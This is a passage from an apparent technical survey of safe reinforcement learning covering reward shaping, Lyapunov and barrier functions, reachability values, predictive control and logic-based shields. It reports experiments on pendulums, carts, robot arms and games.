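Adding a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode does not change the best policy, but it can determine whether the agent learns at all. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain why for Q-learning in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If every estimate starts at the same value q, then after the agent first tries an action, the estimate for that action moves towards r + F + γq. It rises if r + F is greater than (1 − γ)q and falls if r + F is smaller. For shaping to guide the agent early on, steps to a higher potential should raise the estimate and all other steps should lower it. The designer can arrange this by adding a suitable constant b to every bonus F except the last, which is equivalent to lowering the potential by b/(1 − γ).

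Making the potential larger is no substitute. The potential is zero at the end of an episode, so the bonus for the last step is −Φ(s). If q is zero and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, Φ(s) must be below 1 so that the step into the goal looks good, and above 0 so that ending the episode anywhere else looks bad.

Müller and Kudenko tested the shift in an empty grid, where the distance to the goal is a perfect guide. With a reward only at the goal, of the values of b they tried, only the matching one let the agent find the best policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift made the potential strongly negative. Some runs then succeeded very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a state where the time limit had once stopped them, because stopping there had given a large bonus.

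The other two tests used a neural network for the Q-values. In Cart Pole, an episode ends early when a pole tips too far or the cart beneath it leaves its track. With b at zero or below, agents learned faster than without shaping. With b above zero, episodes ended almost at once. With γ = 0.99, b = 1 lowers the potential by 100, so letting the pole fall earns a bonus of about 100. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, b = 1 gave the best results. Episodes there end early when the car reaches the goal, so a bonus for ending helps.

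The rolling cart has the same difficulty. Its margin gives a bonus of −0.6 for braking from distance 9 and speed 3, which discourages even the safe action. Subtracting 10 from every margin raises the braking bonus to +0.4, while holding and accelerating still earn negative bonuses. An agent that brakes first now has a reason to keep braking, and it can learn that braking is better without trying the fatal acceleration. But a cart at distance 0 and speed 2, which is about to crash, now has a potential of −11, so it earns a bonus of 11 for hitting the wall.

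Even the exact distance to the goal can make a poor potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents that could see only 5 by 5 cells of a maze, and used the length of the shortest path around the walls as the potential. Three of ten runs never learned to reach the goal, while all ten runs without shaping did. In the failed runs, an agent collected more undiscounted reward by circling until the time limit than by reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this had misled the agents, and shifted the potential so that reaching the goal would earn more. Two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

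Some recent work uses other models to choose the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains potentials from a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving them during training. Such changes don't alter the best policy, but Wiewiora's equivalence with fixed starting values no longer holds. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model and warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit or misdirect exploration. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys potentials that change during training and lists as an open question how fast they can change before learning becomes unstable.

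### Why shaping cannot impose a rule

Suppose a delivery robot earns a return of 9 by cutting through a forbidden area and 8 by going round it. If the potential at the start is 5, the shaped returns are 4 and 3, and the difference stays 1 whatever the potential. If the best policy under the original reward breaks a rule, it remains the best policy after shaping, and an agent that learns well will find it. To make the robot go round, the designer has to alter the task, such as by adding a failure penalty, or prevent it from entering the area.

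The cart's discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether it crashes or stops safely. If it brakes from distance 9 and speed 3 and then stays where it stopped, its margin remains 6. It gets a bonus of −0.6 at every step forever, which comes to −6 after discounting. If it accelerates instead, it gets −6.9 at once, then 0.1 on each of two steps of useless braking, and finally +1 at the wall, where the potential returns to zero. These later bonuses bring the discounted sum back to −6, so only the original reward makes the crash worse than the stop.

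Shaping should reduce failures during learning because the agent receives the bonus immediately. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) make this argument for a pole balanced on a cart. If the potential falls as the pole leans, the agent gets evidence that tipping over is bad before the crash penalty has spread back to the estimates for earlier states. The bonus changes what the agent learns from its mistakes, but random exploration steps ignore the agent's estimates, so shaping doesn't make those steps safer.

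### Counting deaths with and without shaping

Khabibullaev and Dandekar did count failures, and shaping increased them in their experiment. The agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid through a single gap in a line of lava, and the layout changed with every episode. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with a reward of 0, the same as running out of time. The agents learned with PPO and saw either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. Each version had ten training runs of 3 million steps.

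The potential was the negative of the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. One version measured the distance in a straight line and another along the shortest path around the lava. A third lowered the straight-line potential further in the cells next to the lava. The table also includes the faulty bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat. Deaths are the percentage of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

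| Extra reward | Deaths, 7 × 7 view | Final success, 7 × 7 view | Deaths, 5 × 5 view | Final success, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 76% | 18.7% | 71% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 61% | 58.2% | 71% |
| Straight-line, lowered near lava | 56.3% | 64% | not tested | not tested |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 93% | 43.0% | 89% |
| Faulty progress bonus | 7.7% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

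The straight-line potential more than doubled the death rate and did not reliably speed up learning. The shortest-path potential sped up learning and raised the final success rate, but it also increased early deaths, especially with the smaller view. Agents with the faulty bonus died least because they moved in circles and never learned to cross.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted the extra deaths from the rule for final potentials. All their potentials were negative, so stepping into the lava raised the potential to zero and earned a bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus was about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses for dying and for reaching the goal are equal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has rarely seen the goal cannot have learned this. The negative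 potentials also lay outside the range that Müller and Kudenko had derived for Q-learning, in which the potentials discourage the agent from ending an episode short of the goal.

Lowering the potential next to the lava increased the reward for the last step into it. It also discouraged the agent from taking the correct path, because the only gap lay between lava cells. Raising the whole potential by 1 would turn the bonus for dying into a penalty, but it would also penalize entering the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift only in the maze without lava, so its effect on deaths is unknown.

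The paper presents the death rates as exploratory. The grids were small, the only algorithm was PPO, and the original reward was no lower for dying than for running out of time. A penalty for entering the lava might have narrowed the gap. The experiment still shows that a bonus can preserve the best policy and be harmful during training.

The shortest-path potential also required a complete map of each grid, including the lava, and the agent never saw this map. A designer with such a map could have blocked every step into the lava from the first episode.

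## Functions that certify safety: Lyapunov functions and reachability values, 2001 to 2026

Blocking every step into the lava would work on that grid because the agent can stop in any cell. A machine with momentum may lose the ability to stop in time long before it touches anything forbidden, so its designer needs a function that shows which actions leave a safe path open. Control engineers have used such functions for more than a century. The oldest is the *Lyapunov function*, a non-negative function that decreases along every permitted path of a system, which shows that the system approaches its goal. For example, friction keeps reducing the kinetic energy of a ball rolling on a rough floor, so an engineer can know that the ball must come to rest without calculating where.

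### Controllers that all lower the same function

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which builds on a 2001 conference paper, Perkins and Barto (2002) applied this idea to learning agents. The designer supplies a few controllers that all lower the same Lyapunov function, and the agent learns only when to switch between them.

Let T be the set of states the system should reach, and let L be a function that is positive everywhere outside T. Suppose every action available outside T either brings the system into T or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ. Then the system reaches T from a state s within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. Otherwise, L would have fallen to zero or below by then, which is impossible outside T. With L(s) = 2 and Δ = 0.3, the limit is seven steps. L also never exceeds L(s) before the system reaches T, so the system avoids danger on the way if L is higher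 than L(s) in every dangerous state.

The proof holds however the agent chooses its actions, whether at random or after full training, so exploration cannot break the guarantee. The 1993 robot of Singh and colleagues had no such general guarantee. Perkins and Barto treat its two harmonic functions as Lyapunov functions, and point out that a mixture of two controllers that descend different functions may not keep the useful properties of either. Switching between controllers that all descend the same function avoids this problem.

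One of their four tasks was to swing a pendulum up from rest and bring it upright in the shortest time. Gravity exerts a torque of 1 on the pendulum when it is horizontal, in the units of the task, and the motor could exert at most 0.225. The agent therefore had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The mechanical energy is

1 + cos θ + ½ω²,

where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. It is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. From any state with an energy of exactly 2, the pendulum rises towards the upright position with the motor off. Perkins and Barto could therefore use 2 minus the energy as the Lyapunov function.

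The energy changes at a rate of ω times the torque, so a controller that always pushes in the direction of motion keeps adding energy. Perkins and Barto wrote two controllers of this type, one with full torque and one with half. Both push more gently near positions where the motor and gravity would balance, because the pendulum could stall there. Either controller adds at least a fixed amount of energy in one second, whatever the starting state.

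They compared four agents. The first could choose only between the two energy-raising controllers. The second could also apply full torque in a constant direction, left or right, and the third had only these constant torques. For all three, the motor switched off once the energy reached 2. The fourth agent had the constant torques and a standard balancing controller, and had to steer the pendulum all the way to upright itself. Each agent trained in 25 runs of 20,000 trials, choosing a tenth of its actions at random. After every training trial, it made one test trial without random actions. The program stopped any trial that reached 900 seconds.

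| Controllers available | Longest training trial | First ten tests that reached the goal | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising only | 34.6 s | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Energy-raising and constant torque | 80.9 s | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque, motor off at energy 2 | 171 s | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque and balancing | 900 s (stopped) | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

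Only the first agent brought the pendulum up in every trial. The second agent had the same two safe controllers but could also choose others, and some of its tests ran out of time. If it kept applying the same constant torque, the pendulum could swing in a loop that never gained enough energy. Random exploration broke such loops in training, where no trial lasted longer than 81 seconds, but the tests had no exploration. Reliable success therefore required restricting the agent to the safe controllers, not just including them among its options.

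Because of this restriction, the first agent's final policy took 21.0 seconds, 12 per cent longer than the fourth's. Energy rises slowly when the pendulum is almost still, so the fastest policy briefly pushes against the motion to turn the pendulum round quickly. The first agent could not do this, because it lowers the energy.

The task had no crashes, so these numbers measure how reliably the agents reached the goal, not how often trials were unsafe. Perkins and Barto treat the upper limit on the energy as a safety constraint, since too much energy could damage real equipment. But the second and third agents kept to the same limit, because their motor also switched off at an energy of 2, so the energy-raising controllers added only a guarantee of reaching the goal.

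Designing these controllers also required the pendulum's exact equation of motion. Perkins and Barto concede that an agent with such knowledge could learn in simulation, where failures do no harm. They conjecture that for a machine the designer knows only roughly, a Lyapunov function valid for a class of possible machines would give the same protection.

### A certified region that grows with data

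*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets the agent learn the dynamics with a Lyapunov guarantee in place from the start. The designer supplies a rough model, a Lyapunov function and a controller that works in a small region around the target. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a range of error with each prediction, then learns how the real machine differs from the model. The range is narrow near states the agent has visited and wide far from them.

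The algorithm certifies all states where L is below some level c, provided that L falls everywhere in this region even under the worst prediction within the range of error. The agent cannot leave the region, because it would have to raise L to do so. It then experiments inside the region, choosing actions with uncertain results whose worst predicted outcome is still inside. The new data narrows the range of error, and the algorithm looks for a larger c.

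Suppose L is the distance from the target. From distance 2, the model predicts that the next distance will be between 1.4 and 1.9, and from distance 3, between 2.2 and 3.3. The certified region can include distance 2 but must exclude 3, where the distance might grow. If experiments inside the region narrow the second prediction to between 2.4 and 2.8, the region can extend to 3, as long as L also decreases from every distance in between.

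Berkenkamp and colleagues used the method to improve a neural-network policy for a simulated pendulum without the pendulum ever falling over. The guarantee holds with high probability, and only if the real dynamics are as smooth as the Gaussian process assumes. Checking the region requires testing a fine grid of states, which becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. Later methods plan ahead when exploring with uncertain models, instead of certifying one region around a target.

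### Correcting one action at a time

A Lyapunov function forces the system towards a target, but many tasks only require the machine to stay away from danger. For these, engineers use a *control barrier function* h, which is zero or more on the set of states that the machine must not leave. Each step from s to s′ has to satisfy

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s),

where η is between 0 and 1. The margin h may therefore shrink by at most a fraction η per step, and it never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

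The braking margin can serve as h for the cart rolling towards a wall. At distance 9 and speed 3, the margin is 6. Braking leads to a margin of 6, holding to 3 and accelerating to −1. With η = 1, the next margin must be at least zero, which rules out accelerating. With η = 0.25, it must be at least 4.5, so the cart has to brake. A smaller η makes the cart slow down earlier.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition to correct a learning agent's actions. The agent proposes an action, and a program finds the smallest change that makes it satisfy the condition. A Gaussian process estimates the error in the designer's model, and the program subtracts a safety allowance, typically twice the standard deviation, from the predicted margin. If the current margin is 6 and η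 is 0.5, the next margin must be at least 3. An action with a predicted margin of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 fails, because 3.4 − 0.6 is only 2.8. If the machine's motors are too weak to satisfy the condition, the program picks an action that violates it as little as possible.

The correction alone would keep the machine safe, but the agent could continue proposing the same unsafe actions. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to reproduce the earlier corrections, and add its output to the agent's next proposals. The learning algorithm then improves the corrected policy instead of the unsafe one.

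In their first test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright. The designer's model overestimated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40 per cent. Two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, repeatedly let the pendulum go far outside the limit while learning. With the corrections, neither exceeded the limit during training, and both found good policies sooner and more reliably. Early in training, the corrections often held the pendulum at the edge of the permitted range, but by the end the policy no longer needed them.

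The second test was a chain of five simulated cars, in which the agent controlled the acceleration of the fourth. The agent had to save fuel in heavy traffic, and the barrier kept its car at least 2 metres from its neighbours. The model ignored drag and represented the other drivers' behaviour inaccurately. Almost every trial without the barrier's corrections included a collision, even late in training, while the corrected runs had no violations. DDPG never learned to drive well in this task, with or without the barrier, but its corrected version still kept a safe distance.

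These results depend on a good choice of h. If the cart's designer used the distance d instead of the braking margin, the condition with η = 1 would let the cart accelerate from distance 9 and speed 3 into a state from which it could not recover. Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer supplies a set in which the machine can always remain, and acknowledge that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Their pendulum was easy to keep within the permitted range because, at the edge of that range, the motor could accelerate it more than three times as strongly as gravity did.

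The program also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this computation for learned controllers.

### The largest attainable smallest clearance

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, gives a way to compute a suitable h. It starts from a clearance g(s), which is negative when s is a failure state and zero or more otherwise. The safety value of a state is

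V(s) = max over policies of [min over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ)],

where sₜ is the state after t steps. In words, it is the largest attainable value of the smallest future clearance. If V(s) is zero or more, some policy keeps the machine out of failure forever, so s is in the safe set. If V(s) is negative, every policy fails sooner or later.

For the cart, the clearance is the distance d. Full braking makes the smallest future distance as large as possible, so the safety value is the braking margin,

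V(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2.

At d = 5 and v = 4, V is −1. In the calculation, the cart can roll past the wall, so its distance goes from 5 to 2, 0 and −1 before it stops. When the cart can't stop in time, V therefore also measures how far past the wall it would go.

A program can compute V without comparing whole policies. *CrossSafe* (2026), which develops safety filters that carry over between different robots, gives the equation

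V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)},

where the maximum runs over the states that the available actions lead to. From d = 5 and v = 4, braking, holding and accelerating lead to values of −1, −5 and −10. The best of these is −1, which is smaller than the present distance of 5, so V is −1. If a disturbance such as wind can also push the machine, the value has to allow for the worst case. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it for this purpose through a game between the controller and the disturbance.

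Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* that the set of states with V at zero or more is also as large as possible. Any larger set would contain a state with a negative value, from which every policy eventually reaches a failure, so the machine could not remain in the set. A smaller set would also be safe, but it would forbid some harmless actions and could reduce performance.

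In a low-dimensional system, a program can solve for V on a grid of states. Wang and colleagues say this method is usually limited to systems with fewer than six dimensions. With 50 grid points per dimension, a four-dimensional system needs about 6 million points, while a 14-dimensional one needs more than 10²³.

### Why the learning rule needs a discount

Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid, because the agent can estimate V from the states it visits. But the estimates can get stuck at wrong values when a program updates them with the equation above. Suppose every estimate starts at −3, and a cart is standing still five cells from the wall. The update gives min{5, −3} = −3, no matter how often the program repeats it. The true value is 5, because the cart can stay where it is. The update is not a *contraction*, meaning it does not reliably shrink the difference between two sets of estimates,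 so an initial error can remain forever.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made it a contraction by adding a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) ← (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s′)}.

With γ = 0.9, the first update for the stationary cart gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.2. The second gives −1.48, and the fifth is positive. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate approaches 5 from any starting value. Q-learning can use the same target, with max Q(s′, a′) in place of max V(s′). The ordinary Q-learning target sums rewards, and a sum would let a wide clearance at one moment offset a collision at another.

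The discount also distorts the result. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies such methods to humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues after each step, so a low γ gives little weight to a crash several steps ahead. The table gives the discounted values for the cart's last three states before it hits the wall.

| γ | d = 5, v = 4 | d = 2, v = 3 | d = 0, v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
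| 0.8 | +0.81 | −0.24 | −0.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| 0.99 | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| No discount | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A crash is certain from all three states, yet with γ = 0.8 the first appears safe. The discounted value is never below the true one, because the formula averages the present clearance with a number that is never larger. As γ approaches 1, the values approach the correct ones, but learning slows. With γ = 0.99, the estimate for the stationary cart takes 47 updates to become positive instead of five.

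Several researchers have sought a more exact treatment. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, also use discounting to give the calculation a single solution. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues for adding the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different update, meant to preserve the exact boundary of the set, where the value is zero. In its numerical experiments, the boundary closely matched the one from conventional reachability calculations.

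Fisac and colleagues checked the values from Q-learning against known solutions. They then used related methods to learn safe sets and safety policies for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions, far more than grid methods can handle. The learning rule does not make training safe, because a cart whose estimates start too high has to crash repeatedly to correct them, as in ordinary Q-learning. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, likewise warns that these values take many samples to learn, which makes safety hard to guarantee when a real machine can make only a few attempts. Many designers therefore learn the value in simulation or from a model first. Others train a safety critic, a learned estimate of future failure, alongside the policy.

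### Overriding an action or constraining a plan

An engineer can combine a safety value with a task controller by using a *filter*, which lets the controller act freely until it proposes an action that would take the system out of the safe set, and then substitutes a safe one. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a filter that also intervenes when new measurements cast doubt on its model. With this filter, a real quadrotor learned a suitable controller by reinforcement learning without crashing. The safety analysis treated the quadrotor as a point mass, so a rough model was enough in this case.

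The alternative is to put the safety value into the planner. In *model predictive control*, a planner searches for the best sequence of h actions, where h is the planning horizon, carries out the first one or few, and then plans again from the new state. A crash just beyond the horizon does not count against a plan, so Wang and colleagues add a *terminal constraint*, which requires every plan to end in a state where V is at least zero.

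They argue that filters can be short-sighted. The task controller chooses a course without accounting for the filter, which may later have to force a sharp correction. For example, when the cart is at distance 9 and speed 3, the filter lets it hold its speed for two steps, then makes it brake continuously until it stops at the wall. A planner that penalizes long braking could slow the cart sooner, if its horizon is long enough to include that penalty.

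The terminal constraint would be of little use if the planner could reach a state from which no plan satisfied it. Engineers rule this out with an argument called *recursive feasibility*. Suppose the planner has a valid plan of h actions and carries out the first. The other h − 1 actions still lead to the same end state. That state is in the safe set, so at least one further action keeps the machine in the set. Adding that action gives a new valid plan of h actions. The planner may find a better one, but it always has this one, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

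When the cart is at distance 9 and speed 3, a two-step planner can hold the cart's speed for both steps. This plan ends at distance 3 and speed 3, where the braking margin is zero. After the first step, the planner can keep the second hold and add a braking step, which brings the cart to distance 1 and speed 2, again with a margin of zero.

The argument requires an exact model, an exact safety value and a start inside the safe set. It proves only that a valid plan exists, not that the planner will find it.

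### A robot arm with a heavy load

Wang and colleagues tested the terminal constraint on a robot arm with seven joints. The arm's state has 14 dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint. Before the tests, they trained a neural network to approximate V, using a model of the arm and its surroundings. The experiment therefore tests control with a precomputed value and involves no learning by exploration.

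The network learned partly from the equation that V must satisfy and partly from example states whose values an optimiser had approximated. For these examples, Wang and colleagues replaced the smallest clearance with a sum of terms exp(−αg), where α is a large constant. Each term grows very quickly when the clearance g becomes negative. This gave more accurate estimates than optimising the smallest clearance directly with a gradient-free method, probably because a sum is easier to optimise.

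In simulation, the arm had to carry a heavy object past a cylinder to a target, with less motor torque than normal. Each run lasted 15 seconds, with a new plan every 0.04 seconds. The plain planner avoided collisions only within its horizon. The filter corrected the plain planner's actions with the learned value, and the third controller used the same value in a terminal constraint. Each controller made 100 runs from random starting states at every horizon. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision.

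| Horizon | Plain planner | Filter | Terminal constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 steps | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| 10 steps | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 12 steps | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 15 steps | 84% | 82% | 88% |

With a six-step horizon (only a quarter of a second), the terminal constraint prevented more than half of the plain planner's failures. This advantage shrank as the horizon grew, to one percentage point at 12 steps, because the plain planner could then predict most collisions. The filter was at least as safe as the terminal constraint at every horizon except the longest. Over all 500 runs, the filter failed 77 times, the terminal constraint 83 times, and the plain planner 129 times. With 100 runs per setting, differences of a few points may be due to chance, so the simulation gives no clear safety reason to prefer the terminal constraint over a filter.

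With the terminal constraint and horizons of up to 12 steps, the arm was on average slightly closer to its target than with the filter, and the solver needed about half as many iterations. These averages include only the runs without collisions, so they do not compare exactly the same starting states. The constraint took more computation, however, because the solver had to evaluate the neural network repeatedly. With six steps, planning took an average of 34 of the 40 milliseconds available before the next plan, compared with 10 for the plain planner and 18 for the filter.

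If the recursive-feasibility argument had applied exactly, the terminal constraint would have prevented every collision from a safe start. In 72 of the 83 failures, the arm stayed in the set that the learned value marked as safe until the solver failed to satisfy the safety constraint, and the arm then hit the obstacle. If the learned value was right, a valid plan existed and the solver did not find it. Wang and colleagues explain that the exact value has sharp edges where it has no gradient. The neural network that approximates it is smooth, but its output can still change rapidly, which makes it difficult for a gradient-based solver to use. The planning problem also has many local optima, so the solver may settle on a plan that violates a constraint.

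A wider safety margin did not solve the problem. The planner already required V to be at least 0.05 instead of zero, to allow for errors in the network. Raising this threshold shrinks the set of acceptable plans, which can make a valid one harder to find. In the researchers' experience, it could also make the solver unstable. The network's errors were a separate weakness, because nobody had proved that the arm could always remain in the set the network marked as safe.

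Wang and colleagues then tested the methods on a real arm carrying 7.5 kilograms, slightly more than the 6.8 kilograms in the model. The obstacle was virtual, so collisions did no damage. In ten trials with each method, the arm avoided the obstacle eight times with the terminal constraint, three times with plain planning and four times with the filter. With so few trials, a difference at least as large as eight against three would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if the terminal constraint and plain planning were equally safe. The arm moved more slowly than in simulation, and a separate controller tracked the planned movements. The filter had been the safest of the three methods in simulation at the same 12-step horizon, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why it did so much worse on the real arm.

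## Written rules turned into shields, from 2015

A safety value scores the present state of a machine, but some rules depend on what happened earlier. An automated financial adviser, for example, may have to follow the rule "no recommendation until the customer's objective is known", and whether a recommendation breaks this rule depends on the whole conversation so far. For such rules, researchers borrowed methods from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. A program turns the written rule into a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a breach. Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 to enforce rules on a running system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents.

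### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with a few operators for describing sequences of events. X p means p holds at the next step, G p means p holds at every step from now on, and F p means p holds at some step from now on. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

Suppose that in each step of the conversation the customer writes a message and the adviser then replies. Let *stated* be true if the message contains the customer's objective, and *recommend* be true if the reply recommends a product. With ¬ for "not", a first attempt at the rule is

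¬recommend U stated.

This is too strong, because it requires the customer to state an objective sooner or later, and the adviser cannot ensure that. An adviser who never recommends anything also keeps the rule. With ∨ for "or", the formula becomes

(¬recommend U stated) ∨ G ¬recommend.

This is a *safety specification*, meaning any conversation that violates it does so at a specific step, and no later step can undo the violation.

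An algorithm can translate a safety specification into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the conversation step by step. The automaton for this rule has three states and starts in "unknown". It moves to "known" if the customer states the objective, or to "broken" if the adviser recommends something first, and then stays there. Its state contains everything about the past that matters for the rule.

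### A game against the customer

The automaton detects a breach only when it happens. To prevent one, a program also needs a description of what may follow each action. Suppose the adviser has a chat window and an order form. In the chat, it can ask for the customer's objective, recommend a product or open the form. The form has an optional box for the objective, and its next page always shows a product, which counts as a recommendation. After that page, the adviser returns to the chat. This description is an *abstraction* of the environment. It contains no probabilities, and the only customer information it includes is whether customers state their objective.

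Combining the three automaton states with the two places, chat and form, gives six pairs. Merging the two broken ones leaves five states.

| State | Adviser's action | Next state if the customer then states the objective | Next state if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, unknown | Ask | Chat, known | Chat, unknown |
| Chat, unknown | Open form | Form, known | Form, unknown |
| Chat, unknown | Recommend | Broken | Broken |
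| Form, unknown | Next page | Broken | Broken |
| Chat, known | Ask or recommend | Chat, known | Chat, known |
| Chat, known | Open form | Form, known | Form, known |
| Form, known | Next page | Chat, known | Chat, known |

This is a *safety game*. The adviser chooses the actions, the customer chooses the replies, and the adviser wins if the conversation never reaches "broken". A guarantee has to hold for every possible reply, even though customers are not really trying to make the adviser break the rule.

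The *winning region* contains the states from which the adviser can win whatever the customer does. To find it, a program starts with all states except "broken" and repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead outside the remaining set. The first pass removes "form, unknown", where the only action breaks the rule. The next pass removes nothing, because an adviser in "chat, unknown" can still ask. The three remaining states are the winning region, which is the safe set of this game. "Form, unknown" is an irrecoverable state, like the cart's state five cells from the wall at speed 4.

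The shield allows an action only if every possible reply leads to a state in the winning region. In "chat, unknown" it allows asking and blocks the other two actions. It blocks opening the form, even though that might turn out well, because the customer could leave the box blank. Once the objective is known, the shield blocks nothing. It doesn't move the conversation along, so the adviser could keep asking forever. Planning for Potential later dealt with this by rewarding progress towards a goal in the safety game.

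Now suppose the engineer believes that the form rejects a blank box, and leaves "form, unknown" out of the model. The shield then allows the adviser to open the form, and the first customer who gets past the box by typing a space causes a breach. The guarantee therefore depends on the abstract model including every transition that can occur. An extra transition does not endanger safety, but it can make the shield block harmless actions. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes, so the shield does not guard against such events.

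### The shield in the learning loop

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The post-posed version works even with a finished policy that takes no account of the shield. During learning, however, the designer must decide whether the agent receives a penalty for the unsafe action it proposed or the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one, and the agent updates its estimates for several actions at once.

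Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the abstraction is correct, the shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one action left. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and the observations so far, that action could lead to a later breach whatever the agent did next. The shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so learning algorithms that converge on such processes still converge. Except in simple cases, this requires the agent to see the shield's state as well as the environment's.

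One example is a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. After each change, the inflow valve has to keep its setting for at least three seconds. The inflow is at most 2 litres per second, and the outflow may be zero. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. This limit serves the same purpose as the cart's braking margin, but a program derived it from the rule and the abstraction.

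They tested shields on this tank, on robots in two small grids, on a simulated car driving round a block, and on *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game. In the grids, only unshielded agents received negative rewards. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded submarine followed its rules about when to surface. Shields sped up learning for the car and the tank, tended to speed it up in the grids, and made no difference to it in *Seaquest*.

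The shield's design also affected the results. In the larger grid, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues present reward curves but don't count violations, so the number of unsafe trials prevented is unknown. The grid experiments also used exact abstractions, which are much harder to obtain for a real machine.

### When every action carries some risk

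A safety game treats a one-in-a-million slip like any other event. If every action could go wrong, the winning region is empty and no such shield exists. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use probabilities. For each action a, a program computes p(a), the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a if

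δ p(a) ≤ min p(a′),

where the minimum runs over all available actions and δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If three actions have risks of 2, 3 and 10 per cent, the shield blocks only the last. The safest action always remains available, even when it is dangerous.

Jansen and colleagues tested this shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using a model of ghost behavior learned in small mazes. Each of the 300 training episodes ended when the player collected all the dots or a ghost caught it, so every loss was an unsafe trial.

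| Maze | Ghosts | Unsafe trials, no shield | Unsafe trials, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 96% | 16% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 96% | 60% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 99% | 93% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 100% | 100% | −129 | 340 |

In the largest maze, the shield prevented no unsafe trials, but it raised the score because the player survived longer and collected more dots. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead cannot stop the player from being surrounded before it can win.

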